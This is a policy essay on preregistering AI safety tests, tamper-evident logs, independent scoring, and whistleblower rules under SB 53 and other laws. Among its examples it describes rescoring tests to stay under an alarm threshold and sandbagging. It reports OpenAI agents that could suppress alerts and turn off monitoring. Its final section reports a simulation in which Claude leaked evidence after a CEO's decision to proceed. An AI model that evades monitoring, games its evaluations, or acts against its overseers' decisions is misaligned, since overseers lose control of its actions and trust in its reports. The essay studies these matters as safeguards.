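Trial registration rules changed between the two groups of drugs. The main US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2004 a group of leading medical editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these changes played a major role. But antidepressant makers had also faced lawsuits and a lot of published criticism, so their reporting might have improved substantially without any new rules.

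### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

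Nearly all trials of this size are published, so unpublished trials can't explain much of the drop. A likelier explanation is that researchers could no longer choose their main result after the trial. A team that measures deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure has several chances to find a benefit, and if it hasn't named the main outcome in advance, it can feature whichever one improved. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If their researchers had been free to present that as the main result, roughly half of the later trials might have counted as successes, close to the 57% before 2000.

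As Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge, the comparison still doesn't prove that registration caused the drop. Every early trial was unregistered and every later one was registered, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin did find evidence against some other explanations. For example, about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later treatments weren't held to a tougher comparison.

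A stronger test would compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years, preferably with teams randomly assigned to register or not. An AI company could run that experiment fairly cheaply on its own evaluations.

### Results still missing from the register

Registration shows when a trial's results are missing, but it doesn't make anyone report them. The 2007 law also requires sponsors of many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the whole register and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of these trials (41%) and late for another 964. The remaining 1,523 had no results posted.

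Not all failures to report on time were concealment. Organizations that ran many trials reported far more reliably than those that ran few, presumably because they had staff and routines for it. The US government's trials had the worst record, with 31% reported on time.

A later count by the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the studies that the law very likely covers. This figure may not be comparable to the 36% in DeVito and colleagues' study, because the FDA didn't disclose which period it had examined, as the law firm King & Spalding points out. On March 30, 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

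The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day, and Turner and colleagues cite an estimate that uncollected fines had passed $5 billion. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists eight formal notices, the oldest from April 2021, and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported two more notices in October.

Even a weakly enforced reporting rule may help. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found summary results on the register for 46% of 1,091 trials. It cites 77% for trials under a reporting mandate, though those trials may differ in other ways, such as having sponsors with more staff for paperwork.

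AI companies could use a simpler penalty than fines by refusing to release a model until every listed test has either a result or a written explanation that someone outside the team has accepted.

### Listing AI tests in advance

Few AI developers seem to register their safety tests in advance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software built around a model affects its safety scores, calls the practice "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation." *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, says that developers often publish results from privately developed tests with limited documentation.

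A drug company hopes its trial will find an effect, but an AI company testing for a dangerous ability usually hopes to find nothing, so selective reporting would make its models look weaker than they are. Suppose a model is dangerous enough that 80% of test runs would raise an alarm. A team that runs the test once and reports the result will report no alarm one time in five. A team that runs it five times and reports only the most reassuring result, without altering it, will report no alarm unless all five runs raise one. If the runs are independent, all five will raise an alarm about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the team will report no alarm about two times in three.

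*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that developers register four things before they make a release decision: the kinds of harm they will test for, how rare a failure the test should be able to detect, how they will choose the samples, and what result would change the decision. A useful entry would also state the model version, how many attempts it gets at each question, the scoring rules, and the date the result is due.

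Such a list also removes an excuse for skipping tests. Without a record of what a team planned to test, a manager can't easily check the claim that there wasn't time for the pathogen test. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly argues that registering research that governments may want to restrict makes honest researchers less likely to break a rule by accident, and makes going around the register an obvious violation.

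Publishing the full list could be dangerous, because the questions in a pathogen test may contain sensitive information. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, suggests publishing a hash of a secret plan. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. If a company published the hash in March and showed the plan to a regulator in June, the regulator could recalculate the hash to confirm that the plan hadn't changed. But the company could publish the hashes of ten plans and later show only the most convenient one, so the register should number its entries and companies should have to account for each.

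### A record that no single person can change

Hashes can protect results too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a log for agencies that use AI to assess grant applications, and the same kind of log would also suit safety tests. People can add entries, but linked hashes reveal whether anyone later changes or deletes one. Someone outside the company should keep copies of the hashes, because an administrator with full control could otherwise rewrite the log and recalculate every hash.

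A fixed record protects an entry only after someone has made it. An engineer who fills in the log by hand can leave out an embarrassing run, so the testing software should create the entries itself and include runs that crashed or that somebody stopped. An engineer could still test a private copy of the model without leaving a record, which is another reason to keep few copies of the weights.

The record also needs to show which model the team tested. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running tests in a protected part of a computer chip, which publishes the results together with hashes of the weights and the test code. A company then couldn't present a filtered model's score as the unfiltered model's, but it could still keep the weights and questions secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using the same hashes to confirm that a company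 releases the model it tested. It estimated that the technology was one to four years from being feasible. It also judged that developers' unverified results provide "very little confidence" on their own.

### Separate people to run, score and check

The person who runs a test shouldn't also score it. Ideally the scorer sees only the answers and doesn't know which model produced them or how many correct answers would delay the launch. *Safety Under Scaffolding* used a version of this method, removing traces of the surrounding software from the answers before scoring them. It also found that the choice of scoring method could make a safety effect appear or reverse, so the team needs to set the scoring rules before it sees any answers.

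A second reader should then compare the final report with the register. The reader mainly has to look for listed tests without results and results that don't match the record, which takes patience more than exceptional technical skill. Changes of plan are acceptable if the team explains them.

At Volkswagen, several layers of supervisors approved the deception, so an internal reader may not be enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that independent evaluation addresses a conflict of interest that better test methods can't remove. The independent evaluator could repeat only a random tenth of the tests, chosen after the company had filed its results. It would then have a 10% chance of picking any given falsified result, and about a 41% chance of picking at least one if there were five. It should also repeat any test that came close to raising an alarm, because a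 small change in scoring matters most there.

### How a failed test would pass through the system

Suppose a company registers 20 tests for a new model on March 2. Test 14 measures how many of 200 questions about handling pathogens the unfiltered version answers correctly. If the score is 60 or more, the company will delay the launch and add safeguards. The result is due on March 13.

An engineer starts the test on March 9, but the server fails after 90 questions. The software saves the partial run, and the engineer adds a note about the failure. A full run finishes the next day. Two scorers from another department, who know neither the model's name nor the alarm level, mark 68 answers as correct.

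The head of the evaluation team thinks the first scoring gave too much credit for half-correct answers. This objection may be fair. The team rescores the answers under stricter rules, gets 55, and writes in its draft that the model stayed below the alarm level.

The second reader sees that the score under the registered rules was 68 and sends the draft back. The team may argue for the stricter rules, but it has to report both scores and explain why it changed its method. Because the result is close to the alarm level, an independent evaluator repeats the test. The evaluator uses the hash to confirm the model version, applies the registered rules and gets 64.

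Managers can still decide that the original alarm level was too cautious, but they would have to argue for it openly, because an outside body now holds a result that would contradict a report of no alarm. If the engineer had quietly dropped test 14 instead, the register would have had a blank entry on March 13, and the company couldn't have released the model until someone explained the gap.

### What a complete record can still miss

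The register in this example would not reveal a test that nobody listed, so a team that fears a bad result could leave the pathogen test out from the start. Outside experts could reduce this problem by drawing up a minimum list of tests and asking companies to explain each omission. The team could also set the alarm level so high that no model would reach it, but that level would at least be on record before the result came in.

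Some dangerous findings don't come from planned tests. A researcher may notice something alarming during ordinary work with the model, and if the researcher kept quiet, no register would show that anything was missing. Even a complete record of the planned tests may mislead, because someone can make a model look weaker in tests than it is.

Registration also takes time, and researchers need freedom to explore. If they had to register every quick experiment, some would probably stop experimenting and others would ignore the rule. It seems more sensible to require registration only for tests that inform a decision about release or wide internal use, and have the software record everything else automatically. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests automating the review of research plans, since an automated system could be much faster than the existing reviews of medical research.

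### What laws and companies required in 2026

No single law or company policy described here combines all these elements, though several come close to one of them.

| Element | Closest rule or practice in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests listed in advance | California and New York require developers to publish safety plans | The company has wide discretion over the details |
| Record that nobody can alter | Anthropic plans central records of its critical AI work by January 2027 | This is a company goal, and a central record isn't necessarily unalterable |
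| Separate running and scoring | Some researchers score answers without knowing how the model was set up | It is a research method that companies may choose to adopt |
| Second reader | At least 200 Anthropic employees can read its complete risk reports | They may not see the original test records |
| Repeat runs by an outsider | The EU's code of practice calls for independent outside evaluations | An outside evaluation isn't necessarily a repeat of the company's own test |

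The European code has the firmest rule on outside evaluators. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs the code can avoid an outside evaluation only if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a lot while qualified evaluators are scarce. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that companies may instead comply with the EU's AI law in other ways, and that the European Commission's enforcement begins on August 2, 2026.

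New York came closest to requiring a lasting record of tests. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor first signed, in December 2025, required developers of advanced AI to keep enough detail about their tests and results for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also required annual independent audits, according to the National Law Review.

But the governor signed an amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, repealed and replaced the original text. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers took much of the new version from California's law but kept several important provisions of their own. Delaney and colleagues, writing a month after the change, describe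 the two states' laws as substantially identical, so it is doubtful that the duty to keep repeatable test records survived.

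## California's reporting law for AI developers and evidence on reporting channels

A register of tests can show that a result is missing, but somebody has to tell a person with the power to act. The special protections in SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, cover only certain AI company employees who report extreme dangers. A less noticed provision, which forbids developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risks, is probably more useful against suppression, because any employee in California can report violations of the law.

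### Who can report what, and to whom

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers," companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year count as large and have extra duties. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Companies seldom publish how much computing they used to train a model, so employees at other companies may not know whether the law covers their employer.

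The special protections apply to a "covered employee," someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." These employees may report that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. They may also report that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Both kinds of report are protected if the employee has reasonable cause to believe them, even if the employee turns out to be wrong.

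A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information publicly available elsewhere.

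LawAI points out that these limits exclude a risk of 49 deaths, as well as a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. The definition also excludes any cyberattack that a person directs, however large. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

The threshold also requires a forecast that a tester may be unable to make. A test can show that a model answers most questions about handling pathogens, but not how many people would die if somebody used the answers. An employee who isn't sure the danger is big enough to meet the threshold may decide to say nothing.

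California's statute protects covered employees even when the danger they report still lies in the future. San Francisco Public Press incorrectly reported that employees mostly have protection only after someone has been hurt. Three of the statute's four kinds of "critical safety incident" do involve harm that has already happened, but the list of incidents determines which employees are covered, not which dangers they can report.

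Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Luskin (2025) notes in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law doesn't specify whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Journalists and independent evaluators aren't on the list, so the law may offer little help in disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

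Developers can't use a contract or company policy to block these reports. They must also tell covered employees about their rights, either with a permanent notice in the workplace or in writing every year.

### An anonymous channel that reaches the directors

Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom a report accuses.

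The quarterly rule addresses part of what went wrong at Volkswagen, where supervisors who wanted the cars on sale didn't pass on engineers' objections. Under such a rule, the objections would have reached the board. The rule can't make directors act, but it makes it harder for them to claim later that they weren't told.

Anonymity is harder to provide, because if only two engineers have seen a test result, their manager can guess who reported it. LawAI also points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

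### A contractor, an engineer and a tester

Suppose a large developer's tests suggest that its new model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and managers leave that result out of the safety report published at launch. This probably breaks the law, because SB 53 requires the report to summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.

| Who noticed | Can they safely report the danger itself? | Can they safely report the missing result? |
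|---|---|---|
| A contractor who graded the answers | No | No, unless a court treats them as an employee |
| An engineer who runs the test servers | Probably not | Yes |
| A tester on the company's evaluation team | Yes, if the danger is large enough | Yes |
| A tester at an independent evaluator | No | Not if the developer is the one retaliating |

Contractors have the weakest protection. Both SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law protect employees, and the California Legislature's analysis lists the removal of contractors among the late changes to SB 53. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that they are an employee, but this is too uncertain to rely on before making a report. Contractors could still report critical safety incidents to the state, since SB 53 lets members of the public do so, but the company could then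 end their contract.

The engineer isn't on the safety team and so may not be a covered employee under SB 53. But California's general law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of any law, now including SB 53, to a government agency or a suitable manager. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe that the published report is false or incomplete. If the company had published the result honestly and released the model anyway, the law would probably not have protected a report about it.

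SB 53's whistleblower protections could cover some engineers outside the safety team. The whistleblower part of the law counts a theft of model weights that causes loss of property as a critical safety incident, so on a broad reading, an engineer who protects the company's systems is "addressing" that risk. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only part of it. Courts may have to decide which reading is right, and a ruling would come too late for an employee who needs to know within days.

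The staff tester has the best protection and can report either the danger or the omission. If the company fired the tester afterward, the tester would only have to show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the tester anyway for legitimate reasons. A record of poor performance might be enough if it began before the report, but would look suspicious if it began the week after.

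The tester can also ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing would frighten other covered employees into silence, and the order stays in effect if the company appeals. This could matter more than damages, because a case that takes three years to win would end too late to affect a launch planned for next month.

The financial penalties are weaker. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes. SB 53 lets a successful employee recover legal fees, and LawAI expects they could also win damages. Luskin is less confident, because the law doesn't spell out back pay or compensation.

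### Why the protections narrowed

Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors and board members as well as all employees. According to San Francisco Public Press, lawmakers replaced dozens of lines between September 2 and 5, 2025, shortly before the final vote. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the newspaper he couldn't recall the details of the late changes.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. Gandhi said companies feared losing trade secrets and getting bad publicity, and that if too many people had protection, more might use it unfairly. Linwei Ding's thefts from Google showed that companies have reason to worry about their secrets.

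But the worry is weaker for the reports that SB 53 protects. These reports go to officials or to people inside the company, and California exempts them from its public records law. Officials must also consider trade secrets before sharing the reports with other agencies. Covering contractors would therefore have protected more people who report to the attorney general, without protecting disclosures to competitors. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the newspaper, so leaving them out excludes many possible witnesses.

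### What the company itself must report

Developers must themselves report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

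This duty leaves a gap because companies must report a theft of model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an employee copied the weights of a dangerous model and nobody had yet been hurt, SB 53 wouldn't require the company to tell the state. The European Union's code of practice, by contrast, gives companies five days to report such a theft.

A dangerous test result isn't an incident either. The company may have to include it in a published report or a confidential summary, but it has no general duty to warn the state as soon as it gets the result. Even if the office did receive a warning, LawAI doubts that the office could make the company change anything.

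The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety plans. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That defense could protect a team that had sincerely convinced itself not to trust an alarming test, but not managers who removed the result because it was alarming.

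Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must explain each kind of redaction as far as secrecy allows and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions to see whether the company had removed trade secrets or information that would embarrass it.

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

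### Little visible use so far

The public can't yet tell whether any employee has made a report under SB 53. The reports are confidential, and the attorney general doesn't have to start producing yearly summaries until January 1, 2027. The emergency office's summaries of company incidents begin on the same date.

SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, which was the law's first big test, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener called that a mistake. The break-in injured nobody, as far as is publicly known, and it is hard to see how it could have caused a billion dollars in damage.

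California relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI in November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) mentions no claim under SB 53. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant per violation of the unfair competition law. That looks small beside SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but courts may count each misled customer as a separate violation. Xinhua also reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents.

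According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the state notes in its complaint that OpenAI had disclosed in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. This comes close to SB 53's definition of an incident. The law requires a report when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce that behavior. The details needed to tell whether these agents met that standard aren't public, and neither is whether OpenAI filed a report.

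The clearest accusation under SB 53 came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project. In September it said OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and hadn't done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is right, the attorney general could seek a penalty, because SB 53 makes a large developer's published safety plan binding. An outsider could spot this problem by reading OpenAI's website, but an insider would have to report a test result that the company kept private.

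California is already revising its approach. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On November 18, the state announced its next steps toward mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

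*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, supports the law's basic approach of letting companies manage risks while the state checks their claims. It says California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have taken up similar frameworks, so other states could inherit the gaps in California's definitions.

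### Europe's rules and the proposal in Congress

European rules protect a wider group, at least on paper. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise not to retaliate against anyone who learned about a systemic risk through work for the company and reported it to the authorities. "Anyone" seems to include contractors. Under the code, companies should also let staff challenge decisions about risk and give risk assessors incentives to estimate it correctly.

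Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblowing directive has also given enforceable protection to employees whose contracts fall under EU law, and they can write to the European AI Office through an online tool. Unlike SB 53, the directive covers family members, which would be valuable around San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. But most researchers there don't have European contracts, so they have to rely on the company's promise.

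The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and contractors across the United States. They could tell members of Congress, among others, about AI-related violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to the public. An employee who won a retaliation case could get the job back with double the lost pay, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

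Gitau and colleagues support the bill and want to strengthen it. Their best objection is to the wording on a company's failure to respond, which might require an employee to prove both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could point to almost any response in its defense, and even a manager's order for one more test might count.

The bill also doesn't protect people at outside evaluators, because they work for neither the developer nor the government. It covers only violations of federal law, so it wouldn't protect someone merely for reporting a breach of SB 53.

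The bill is not yet law. Senators introduced it on May 15, 2025, and sent it to a committee, according to the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no further action as of June 2026, and in August the bill's supporters were still urging Congress to act. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

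### What the companies promise

Company policies can fill some of the gaps in the law. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that only OpenAI, of the seven developers it graded, had published its full whistleblowing policy. Others may have published theirs since.

In its 2025 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy to the official in charge of it, and a route to the board for reports about that official. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep people from raising safety concerns in public. SB 53 gives no comparable right to speak publicly, but a company can rewrite its own policy.

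If a company publishes its reporting policy, employees and outsiders can check whether it protects contractors and whether it sends complaints about a manager to that same manager, but they can't tell from the policy whether anyone responds to complaints.

### Would people report?

Most people think they would report wrongdoing, but far fewer do. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange tested this in *To defy or not to defy* (2012). An experimenter at a university in Amsterdam asked each student to write a statement encouraging other students to join a study of sensory deprivation. He told them that the study had badly frightened earlier participants and that a research ethics committee was still considering it. After he left the room, students could write the statement, refuse, or report him to the committee by putting a form in a mailbox.

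Of the 149 students, 76.5% wrote the statement, 14.1% refused without reporting the experimenter, and 9.4% reported him. When the researchers described the situation to a separate group of 138 students, 64.5% predicted that they would report it. Personality tests did little to distinguish the students who reported from the others.

The experiment shows how people behaved in a controlled situation, which surveys can't do, but not how often AI researchers would report a suppressed test. The students had known the experimenter for only a few minutes and had no salary to lose, and the reporting channel was a box in the next room. An engineer has more at stake but also more time to think, expert knowledge and perhaps colleagues who agree, so the real rate could be higher or lower. A safer conclusion is that a company shouldn't judge its reporting channel by asking staff whether they would use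 it.

The low rate also suggests that the number of people who know about a finding matters. If each person had a 9.4% chance of reporting it, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be about 26% with three people and 63% with ten. Colleagues don't decide independently, since each may wait for someone else to report or take the others' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Even so, restricting a finding to a few people probably makes it much less likely that anyone will report it.

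Some people also stay silent because they don't realize there is something to report, as the CDC team leader did for a month in 2014. SB 53's notice of employees' rights would help more if it gave examples of what to report, such as a published safety report that leaves out a failed test.

### Would anyone answer?

In *Paper versus practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by contacting them with inquiries about possible misconduct. At about a fifth of the companies, he ran into an obstacle that would have hindered a real report.

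Because Soltes made the inquiries himself, he could find failures that don't appear in a company's own statistics. A company with a broken hotline receives no complaints and may think it has no problems. But he couldn't tell whether companies would have investigated a real allegation honestly, or whether their employees trusted the hotline enough to use it. A large AI developer could copy the first part of his test for almost nothing by having someone outside the company submit a harmless test report every few months.

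In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records of real reports from a large hotline provider that covered many publicly traded American companies. Companies that received more internal reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were lower.

This doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Managers who encourage people to speak up may also run better companies in other ways, and every company in the data had paid for a hotline. The study is still good evidence against treating a large number of reports as a sign of a bad company. An AI developer whose channel receives no reports in a year should probably check whether the channel works before taking that as a good sign.

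Neither study covered dangerous findings at AI companies. Most hotline reports concern matters such as harassment or fraud, which managers already know how to handle. Investigating a claim that an evaluation gave a model too few attempts requires someone who understands evaluations, and the company's few experts may be the people accused.

### How often reporters suffer for it

Estimates of retaliation vary a lot with the method. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2021) found that 79% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. This figure covers ordinary workplace reports as well as major scandals. But it reflects what employees believed, and a manager's coldness or a poor review can have causes other than retaliation. Such a large increase in about three years also suggests that the figure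 is sensitive to how or when researchers ask.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined fraud cases at large American companies. Among employees named as having exposed the fraud, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. The sample wouldn't include employees who raised a concern quietly and got it fixed, so the figure overstates the risk of making an ordinary report, though it may be a fair guide to the risk of exposing a scandal.

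Comparable figures for AI companies are hard to find, and most of the evidence is individual testimony. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in a public letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns.

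Sayidali and colleagues also describe a dispute from January 2026. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The timing alone can't show why she was fired. SB 53's rule on the burden of proof exists for disputes like this, but the law's protection might not have applied, because harm to children from an ordinary product isn't necessarily a catastrophic risk. To be protected, she would probably have needed to show that she reported a suspected violation of law.

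### When the reporter is an AI model

In July 2026 Anthropic published research in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a whistleblower in a simulation. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes how researchers placed the model in a fictional Anthropic safety team, gave it access to staff messages and files, and told it to "do the right thing, even when it's hard." Claude found conflicting safety results for a model that was about to launch and emailed a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and would proceed. Claude answered that it respected his decision, then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee and helped her leak it. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, acknowledged that some people would welcome this, since Claude had gone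 to the top first and the launch might have been dangerous. But he called the behavior "AI out of control" because nobody had told the model to leak anything and it was unclear who would be accountable. Anthropic also called it misaligned. Maury Shenk, who runs another AI alignment company, objected to reading much into the result, since researchers can design such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. The simulation therefore can't show how often Claude would do this in a real office. SB 53 would protect a real employee given such evidence for taking it to the attorney general, if her job made her a covered employee or the launch broke the law, but not for leaking it to the public.
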